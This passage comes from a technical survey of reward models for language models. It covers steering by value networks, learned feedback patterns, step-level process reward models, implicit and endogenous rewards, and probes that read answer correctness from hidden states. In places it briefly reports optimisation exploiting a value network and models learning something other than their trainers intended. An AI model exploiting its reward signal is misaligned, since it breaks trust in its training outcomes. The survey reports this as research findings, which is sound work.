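| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 | 71.8 / 70.7 / 56.3 |
| SHP, Hermes3-8B | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 65.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 | 85.1 / 89.0 / 81.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes3-8B | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 | 86.8 / 78.7 / 75.8 |

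Pref-CTRL beats RE-Control in every cell, but the gains are small outside the first row. Each test used 1,000 prompts, so the rise from 85.5 to 85.7 is a net change of two answers. Ashrafi and colleagues mark it as statistically significant, which is hard to believe. The gain in the first row depends on the judge, at nearly 7 points with the Llama model but only 0.2 with the GPT model. More encouragingly, value networks trained on one dataset kept an advantage of about 2 points on two others. On HH-RLHF with Hermes3-8B, Pref-CTRL also beat best-of-N with all three judges, though by only 0.4 points with the Llama judge.

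The margin loss was unreliable on its own. Without the third term, the win rate for Vicuna on HH-RLHF fell below RE-Control's with all three judges, in one case from 85.4 to 82.5 percent. Ashrafi and colleagues suspect that the edits had begun to exploit the value network. If so, Cobbe and colleagues had the same problem when they gave their verifier too many solutions to choose from.

### Feedback that remains in the policy

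In all these methods, researchers build a score and then apply it to a model. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues instead took models already trained on feedback and tested whether a probe could recover that feedback from their activations. They call the changes in a model's activations that help it do well on its training feedback "learned feedback patterns". If the recovered feedback differed from the real feedback, the model might have learned something other than what its trainers intended.

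For that comparison, they needed a case where they knew the real feedback exactly. They trained small models to complete film reviews and calculated the reward from a published list of words that people had rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). Each text's reward was the sum of its word ratings divided by five, kept between −10 and 10. Two other tasks used preference pairs, one to make models more helpful and harmless and the other to make them more toxic. The models ranged from 70 million to about 2 billion parameters.

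Marks and colleagues picked the five layers whose MLP weights had changed most during training. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations from these layers. These networks rewrite a dense vector as a combination of a few features, which are often easier for people to interpret. They then wrote sets of three nearly identical sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They treated the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as positive feedback, and the distance between "awful" and "okay" as negative feedback. They trained a linear probe to predict these signed distances from the sparse features, then rescaled its predictions for individual words to compare them with the ratings in the list. For example, a negative prediction for "precious" would count as a divergence if the list rated the word as positive.

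As a check, GPT-4 described the features and judged which ones were relevant to the training task. The features it judged relevant were similar to those active when the probe predicted positive feedback.

The probe on the trained model might pick up ordinary sentiment as well as learned feedback. The experimenters supplied the plus and minus signs themselves, and a language model can tell "great" from "awful" before anyone rewards it for positive reviews. Burns and colleagues had already read the sentiment of film reviews from models without any such training. Choosing the layers that changed most reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. To separate sentiment from learned feedback, researchers would need to fit the same probe in the same way to the model as it was before the reward training.

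## Process reward models and rewards from token probabilities, 2022 to 2025

Over the same years, researchers developed two other ways to judge an answer in more detail than a single final grade. Process reward models (PRMs) score each step, and implicit rewards come from token probabilities.

### Human labels for each step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared step labels with final-answer labels on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of math word problems. Annotators read a model's solution beside a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every earlier step counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The 1,560 annotated solutions gave 9,856 step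 labels.

The process reward model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct, while the outcome reward model learned to predict, at the same points, whether the final answer would be right. Each then helped choose among 96 solutions written by the same 70-billion-parameter model. The chosen answer was wrong 14.1 percent of the time with the process model, 14.8 percent with the outcome model, and 22.3 percent with a majority vote.

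Uesato and colleagues also measured trace error, which is how often a solution with the right final answer contains a wrong step. It was 3.5 percent with the PRM, 4.4 percent with the outcome model and 11.4 percent with the majority vote. The gap between the two reward models means little, because annotators disagreed so often that the PRM's figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5 percent, depending on whose judgment counted. The researchers were surprised that the outcome model's predictions agreed better with the step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on, but they cautioned that this may be specific to GSM8K.

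In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels. They used GPT-4, a harder set of competition problems called MATH, and far more labels. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. When choosing solutions to label, the researchers favoured those that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

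With up to 1,860 solutions to choose from, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2 percent of the 500 test problems. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9 percent, the outcome model 63.8 percent and majority voting 61.3 percent.

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They trained the small reward models on the same solutions, with labels from the large PRM instead of people. Step labels worked better than whole-solution labels at every amount of data tested. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked better than checks of the final answer, which reward solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

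### The training loss and the score for a whole solution

After each step t, a PRM outputs a probability qₜ that the step is correct. The usual loss, which Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, write out, is binary cross-entropy:

loss at step t = −[cₜ log qₜ + (1 − cₜ) log(1 − qₜ)]

Here cₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the objective for such data. If the first error is at step j, the loss for the solution is

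−log q₁ − … − log qⱼ₋₁ − log(1 − qⱼ)

Suppose a PRM gives three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct. If the first error is in the third step, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.69. If it is in the second step, the loss is 0.11 + 1.61 = 1.72, and the third step doesn't count.

Ranking whole solutions requires reducing each solution's step scores to one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, take the lowest, and Gan and colleagues take the last. These rules can rank solutions differently. For example, if solution A has ten steps that each score 0.95, and solution B has three steps that score 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99, then B ranks higher by the product (about 0.69 to 0.60) and by the last score, but A ranks higher by the lowest score.

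| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.69 | B |
| Lowest step | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.99 | B |

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what a score means. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Longer solutions then score lower because they have more steps that could be wrong. If each score instead covers all the steps so far, as with Uesato and colleagues' labels, multiplying would count doubt about an early step again at every later step, so the last score is the natural choice.

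Scores can also be used in a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. This lowered Uesato and colleagues' error rate by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring solution, but Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a 2023 method that Yuan and colleagues describe and reimplement, replaces the annotators with sampling. A language model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and a program checks the final answers. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that end correctly, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does. Hard labels are lenient, since a partial solution that succeeds only one time in ten has a 57 percent chance of being labeled 1 with eight continuations.

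Sampling also takes a lot of computation. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, labeling one solution means generating 80 continuations. Yuan and colleagues estimated that data collection and training together took 38.8 times as much computation as training on final-answer labels alone. The extra computation is one reason to look for step scores in hidden states that the policy has already computed.

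Sampled labels also differ from human ones in measuring a step's value rather than its validity. A valid first step gets a label near zero if the model can't solve the problem, and a mistake gets a high label if the model usually notices and corrects it. Yuan and colleagues object that soft labels are too low when the model is weak. That is a fault for judging the reasoning, but the low label is correct as a value estimate.

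### Modelling errors and repairs

Current reasoning models often correct themselves, which is awkward for labels that stop at the first error. Gan and colleagues' method, reasoning state propagation, allows for recovery. After each step, the solution either is in a good state or contains an unresolved error. The model predicts two probabilities for the step: "break", that it spoils a good state, and "repair", that it fixes a bad one. If g is the probability of a good state, then

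new g = g × (1 − break) + (1 − g) × repair

If g is 0.4 and the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, the new g is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.92, whereas a product of step scores can never rise.

Two small MLP heads compute the probabilities from hidden states at special tokens placed before and after the step, and the whole network trains along with them. The final g depends on every earlier break and repair, so a label for the final answer also trains the predictions at earlier steps. Gan and colleagues could therefore combine a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled data with a larger set of solutions labelled only as right or wrong. They tested each kind of label separately:

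| Training labels | Best-of-N | Search | Finding errors | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Outcome labels alone were almost as good as the combination for choosing a finished answer but much worse for finding errors, as expected if success and validity are different targets. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered all four results by 0.8 to 3.3 points.

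In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with Gan and colleagues' rewards averaged 65.4 percent on six benchmarks, against 63.0 for ordinary GRPO with verifiable rewards. All of that gain came from AIME, a small competition set on which the policy scored nearly 16 points higher than GRPO. Its average on the other five benchmarks was slightly lower than GRPO's. A policy trained with a standard PRM, which had learned from step labels, averaged 59.0 percent, just below the untrained policy's 59.2.

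### Deriving the implicit reward

Implicit rewards come from a standard feature of reinforcement learning for language models. Training usually penalises the policy π for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally a copy of the policy from before training. For each prompt x, the policy tries to maximise the average, over its own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

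π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The policy can't change the first term, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this result and cites earlier work for it, including the paper that introduced DPO.

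For example, suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, as the rewards do. Adding log Z, which is 0.62, to each log ratio recovers the rewards.

The first term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. DPO trains the language model directly on preferences by putting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the trained policy can also score answers.

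### A process reward without step labels

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the log ratio is a sum:

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ β log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)]

where y₍<ₜ₎ means the tokens before position t. Each token has its own reward, positive if the trained model finds it more likely than the reference model does. Adding up the token rewards within a step gives a reward for the step. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM. Other writers use the term more loosely, as in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), where it covers many methods that avoid step labels.

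Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total has a meaning. If qₜ is the sum of the token rewards up to position t, then

qₜ = β log (average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations)

where r is the implicit reward of the finished answer. The proof is short. By definition, exp(r/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the full answer. Averaging it over the reference model's continuations cancels the part of the ratio that comes after position t, which leaves the ratio for the text so far. The total is therefore a kind of value estimate. It lies between the average reward of the continuations, which it approaches when β is very large, and their maximum, which it approaches when β is near zero.

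This identity holds for any two language models, even badly trained ones. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the model's score for the finished answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is correct, so only experiments can show whether the method works.

Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. They tested the PRMs on best-of-N selection with three generators and three values of N. The implicit PRM trained with DPO averaged 50.4 percent accuracy, against 47.8 for their version of Math-Shepherd and 49.1 for the best existing PRMs they tried. Implicit PRMs trained with other objectives averaged between 45.7 and 49.4. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no consistent improvement.

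More than half of this improvement was available before Yuan and colleagues trained anything. A single sampled solution was right 39.1 percent of the time on average, and choosing solutions by the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no reward training and no reference model, raised that to 45.8 percent. Best-of-N also tests only whether the selected solution is correct, so it does not measure how accurate the individual step rewards are.

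Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an implicit PRM with DPO made it a better judge but reduced the share of test problems it solved itself from 45.2 percent to 25.8 percent.

Yang and colleagues also point out that the size of an implicit reward tends to grow with the number of tokens, which is a weakness in reasoning tasks because wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones. Some methods therefore add a length penalty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one of them, DICE.

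### The endogenous reward

Implicit reward models still need labels or preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that ordinary next-token training already produces a reward, which they call endogenous. They start from the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

Their argument treats the writers of the training text as experts who were nearly maximising some unknown reward, and asks which reward would explain their choices. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. One version of it looks for a function Q(s, a), the expected future reward after adding token a to text s, that makes the observed text as likely as possible. Next-token training solves the same problem, with the logits in the role of Q. If the scaling constant is 1, the value of the text so far is

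V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

and the reward for a token is Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text with the token added. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the token's reward can also be written as

log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Summing the token rewards over an answer cancels every V term except the one at the prompt. The reward for the whole answer is therefore its log-probability plus a constant for that prompt, so rewards rank answers to the same prompt in order of probability. The rewards for single tokens are less well determined, because adding the same number to all the logits at one position shifts reward from one token to its neighbour without changing any probability.

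The probability a model gives an answer indicates the answer's quality only to the extent that the training text was good. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2 percent, compared with 70.1 for the trained reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The endogenous reward scored much higher than Skywork on chat (84.7 percent against 69.5) but lower on mathematics, code and safety. On the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4 percent, about the level of guessing, and Skywork did no better.

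The score depended on the instructions. The model ranked 76.9 percent of academic pairs correctly with a prompt about academic preferences, but only 30.4 percent with a prompt about entertainment.

Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. In their printed example, the original model drifts into nonsense and stray Python code while the trained one gives a clear solution, so some of the gain may come from cleaner endings to its answers. They prove that a second round would bring no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward. They also warn that rewarding a model for outputs it assigns high probability could reinforce its errors and biases.

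### Rewards for confidence

Self-certainty rewards, which Li and colleagues mention as a related method, reward a model for being confident in its own predictions. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward based on the log-probability of each token. At any one position, the most likely token always gets the highest reward. This helped in mathematics, raising a fine-tuned Qwen model's average on six benchmarks from 44.1 to 48.9 percent. The gains in writing were smaller and less consistent, and the text became more templated and less varied, a problem Wang and colleagues call triviality bias. Their correction adds the log ratio between the fine-tuned model and its earlier version, with little weight on tokens that are already very likely. This raised the mathematics average to 50.2 percent and improved most of the writing scores.

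### LaSeR's last-token score

LaSeR, by Yang and colleagues, avoids the length problem by reading an implicit reward from a single token. They imagine that the model, after finishing a solution, must output one more token z to declare it correct. The derivation above then applies to that token alone, and gives the reward for a solution as

β log [π(z | x, y) / π_ref(z | x, y)] + β log Z(x, y)

For z, they choose a special token that the model never normally uses. In the Qwen models, the reference probability of that token at the end of a solution is about e⁻²³ and hardly varies. This makes Z almost exactly 1, so its term disappears, and lets a constant replace the reference model. With β = 0.1, the score becomes

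s = 0.1 × (log π(z | x, y) + 23)

The model never has to output z. Training aims for a log-probability of z of −13 after a correct solution, which gives a score s of 1, and −23 after a wrong one, which gives 0. The higher target is a probability of about two in a million, too small to disturb normal writing. The squared error (s − r)², where r is the verifiable reward, is added to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss with a weight of 0.1. Correct and incorrect solutions get equal total weight in this term. Later in training, the score also contributes a tenth of the advantage, the signal used to train the policy to favour some answers over others.

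The next table compares LaSeR with ordinary GRPO. The verification score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in judging its correct solutions and its accuracy in judging its incorrect ones. The GRPO models judged their solutions in response to a written prompt.

| Starting model | Problems solved, GRPO | Problems solved, LaSeR | Verification, GRPO | Verification, LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
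| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 77.6 |

LaSeR improves problem solving slightly and verification substantially. On solutions from the Qwen model, it scored 79.6 in verification with one extra token, while a separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 80.0. However, the GRPO models were not trained to judge solutions, so the table doesn't show whether LaSeR's token works better than an ordinary reward head trained on the same labels.

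Outside mathematics, the verification score during training was only 65 to 70. Adding it to the training signal lowered performance, so Yang and colleagues left it out of non-mathematical training. They suspect that the model is weaker on general questions and that the 1.5-billion-parameter model supplying the labels made too many mistakes.

### Token probabilities as readouts of hidden states

All of these rewards are calculations on hidden states. If h is the top-layer hidden state and uᵥ is token v's vector in the vocabulary matrix (the model's output matrix), the log-probability of that token is

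log π(v) = uᵥ·h − log Σ exp(uₖ·h)

where the sum runs over all tokens k in the vocabulary. The first term has the same form as a reward head, with uᵥ as the weight vector. LaSeR's score is therefore close to the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, which also read a reserved token's vector with a gain and a bias. Lightman and colleagues' PRM gives its verdict on each step as a single token too. If only the "positive" and "negative" tokens are possible, the probability of "positive" is σ((u₊ − u₋)·h), exactly a linear classifier on the hidden state.

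A reward head scores an answer by projecting one hidden state onto one learned direction. An implicit reward for a whole answer instead uses the hidden state before every token and projects each state onto the direction for the token that came next. It therefore uses different weights to score two answers that have the same meaning but different words.

### Why implicit reward models generalise differently

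To study the effects of this difference, Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with models that have a reward head, using the same starting models, data and Bradley–Terry loss. Their theory assumes frozen hidden states, in which case the words of a new answer affect a reward head's score only through that answer's hidden state.

The simplest case for an implicit reward model is a one-word answer. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No". The sum over the vocabulary cancels, so the difference between the two log-probabilities is (u_Yes − u_No)·h, where h is the hidden state and u_Yes and u_No are the output vectors for the two words. Training therefore changes only those two vectors. The vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" stay the same, so the model doesn't learn which of them is better. Razin and colleagues proved that in this setting the implicit model's accuracy on unseen words stays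 at exactly 50 percent, however well organised the hidden states are. A reward head can rank the new words correctly if the hidden states separate them in the same way as "Yes" and "No".

For longer answers, the update compares every position in the new answer with every position in the training answers, multiplying the dot product of the two hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same but can be negative when they differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place. Training on a preferred answer can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

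In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four fixed answers expressing agreement were always preferred to four expressing disagreement, and both kinds learned to rank them perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the models with a reward head still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing.

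Larger experiments trained all the weights of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, and the other from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics solutions. For the chat models, "new wording" means the test answers paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish, and "new subject" means mathematics and code. For the mathematics models, "new wording" means a different set of mathematics answers, and "new subject" means chat and code.

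| Trained on | Tested on | Reward head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar data | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The reward head's advantage was largest when the mathematics models were tested on new wording, where the implicit models' accuracy fell almost to chance. Razin and colleagues tested two possible explanations, that the reward head reads only the last hidden state and that it uses no reference model, but neither explained the gap.

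They also rejected the idea that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. In a test on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, an implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the reward-head model. Yet the implicit model couldn't produce a single valid route. An implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has risen compared with the reference model, so an answer can get a high reward even if its probability is still tiny.

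The equations assume frozen hidden states, so they describe a linear probe even better than they describe the reward models in these larger experiments. They give a reason to expect probes to handle new wording when the hidden states represent it in a similar way, but no reason to expect the same for new subjects. On new subjects, the chat-trained implicit models were nearly ten points more accurate than the models with a reward head, and Razin and colleagues left the explanation to later work.

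## Evidence that hidden states show whether an answer is right, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, several groups trained probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, using labels from known solutions. The probes did well enough to make hidden-state rewards look feasible. But many of the reported figures mix the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what matters for a reward, with the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones.

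### Intermediate answers in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often write an answer partway through a long chain of thought, express doubt about it and try again. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used these intermediate answers to train probes on six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

1. Split the trace into chunks, starting a new one where a phrase such as "wait" or "alternatively" signals a fresh attempt.
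2. Have another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, find the answer in each chunk and mark it right or wrong against the known solution. Merge any chunk without an answer into a neighbour that has one.
3. Record the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token.
4. Train a small MLP probe to predict the mark, weighting the loss because most of the answers are right.

The best settings often had no middle layer in the MLP, which made the probe linear. On new problems from the dataset it was trained on, a probe usually had an AUC above 0.7, and the best passed 0.9 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The probes were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy) of 0.10 or less for 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

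The next table gives AUCs for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, when the probe moved to other datasets. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from mathematics to logic. On AIME, all three could still rank answers, but their probabilities were badly off, with calibration errors of 0.25 or more. The AIME test had only 30 problems, so the 0.81 in the bottom row is uncertain.

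Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the next intermediate answer's correctness before the model had written it. On MATH, accuracy was about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69 percent at the halfway point and 79 percent at its peak. About 77 percent of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" might be almost as accurate as the probe at its peak. Always predicting "right" would not produce a high AUC, however.

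They then used the probe to stop the model early, cutting off its reasoning once an intermediate answer scored above a threshold and taking that answer as final. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6 percent and the model wrote 19 percent fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, it wrote 24 percent fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2 percent. Stopping after a fixed number of attempts gave 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 87.4 percent for the probe with a threshold of 0.8, which used a similar number of tokens.

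### Pooled and within-question ranking

Zhang and colleagues' AUCs all compare right and wrong answers pooled across different problems, so they could partly reflect how hard the problems are.

Suppose a model answers an easy question 100 times and gets 90 right, then answers a hard question 100 times and gets 10 right. A probe that detects only difficulty scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. The 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones form 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 8,100 of these pairs and ties in 1,800. AUC counts a tie as half a success, so the probe's AUC is 0.9.

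| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 900 | 450 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 900 | 450 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 100 | 0 |

The probe is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled AUC is 9,000/10,000, or 0.90. Within each question, however, it gives every answer the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. Best-of-N with this probe is therefore a random choice, which is right 90 percent of the time on the easy question and 10 percent on the hard one.

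Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give a similar example and show that the problem occurs in practice. They compared ways of getting a confidence score from a model without a probe, then used the scores to weight a majority vote. Asking the model to rate its answer 0 or 1 gave the best calibration after rescaling, with an error of 0.005. But this score ranked a right answer above a wrong one to the same question only 52.2 percent of the time, and the weighted vote needed only 10 percent fewer samples than an ordinary vote to reach the same accuracy. P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked about its answer, ranked 62.3 percent of the pairs correctly and reduced the number of samples by 46 percent, though its calibration error was larger, at 0.030.

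Zhang and colleagues' early-stopping results don't show whether their probes can tell right from wrong answers to the same problem, because a probe that detected only difficulty would also save tokens by stopping quickly on easy problems and letting the model continue on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues also didn't control for how far into the trace an answer came or how long its chunk was.

Another method provides some evidence that reasoning traces carry a signal that distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes an experiment by Iwase and colleagues, who cut traces short and had the model rewrite the rest. Traces with right answers led to the same answer again more often than traces with wrong answers, with AUCs within single problems of 0.54 to 0.80.

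### Choosing between answers to the same question

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether a probe can tell from hidden states if an answer is right. They found that a probe works best on the hidden state at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table gives pooled AUCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect a model's reading of a sentence.

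| Hidden state read at | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The first row shows how well a probe can predict whether the answer will be right before the model gives it. On TriviaQA, reading the exact answer raises the AUC by only 0.09, so the question alone could account for much of the pooled result. Reading the end of the whole response is worse than reading the end of the question.

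The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one the probe scored highest. They compared this choice with a majority vote, a random pick and the model's greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at each step. Choosing by the probe raised accuracy on all three tasks, which a probe that detected only question difficulty could not have done. The probe helped most where the model did not clearly tend to give the right answer, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points.

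The probes transferred poorly to new tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a score that needs no training, the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer. When they did, the training and test tasks mostly used similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions.

### Inside-Out and its measure of knowledge

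Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a within-question measure and used it to ask whether models hold facts they don't express. For one question and one way of scoring answers, they define

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if every pair is in the correct order and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used one wording.

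The test set had about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each of three models produced 1,000 sampled answers and one greedy answer per question, and the researchers added the known correct answer if it was missing. They compared a linear probe with three "external" scores, which use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

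To keep the probe from merely detecting how difficult a question was, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. Ordinary training data would contain mostly right answers to questions the model can answer and wrong answers to questions it can't, so a probe could succeed by recognising the questions. Using the model's own mistakes also made it harder for the probe to succeed by rejecting answers to which the model assigned a low probability.

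One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for the six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
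| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The probe puts all eight pairs in the right order, although it gives both correct answers a probability below one half. It ranks BMW fifth, while the model gives BMW a probability of 0.761, so in this case, at least, the probe's ranking does not just reflect the model's preference.

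The probe had a higher average K than every external score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. P(True) was always the best external score, and the probe's lead over it averaged 57 percent for Gemma, 14 percent for Llama and 40 percent across the three models. These leads are relative, so 40 percent could mean a K of 0.70 against 0.50. The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples of the same four kinds of question, while the external scores had no training, so some of the lead may come from the labels. They did not test the probe on other kinds of question.

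Raising K helped much less when the probe had to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
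| Probe, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet choosing answers with its probe beat choosing the most probable answer by only half a percentage point. K can be high even when selection fails. If one right answer outscores 99 of 100 wrong ones, K is 0.99, but best-of-N still picks the one wrong answer that scored higher.

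When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe's average rose to 32.0 percent. On about 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-N can't use this information because it chooses only among answers the model writes.

### Predicting success from the question alone

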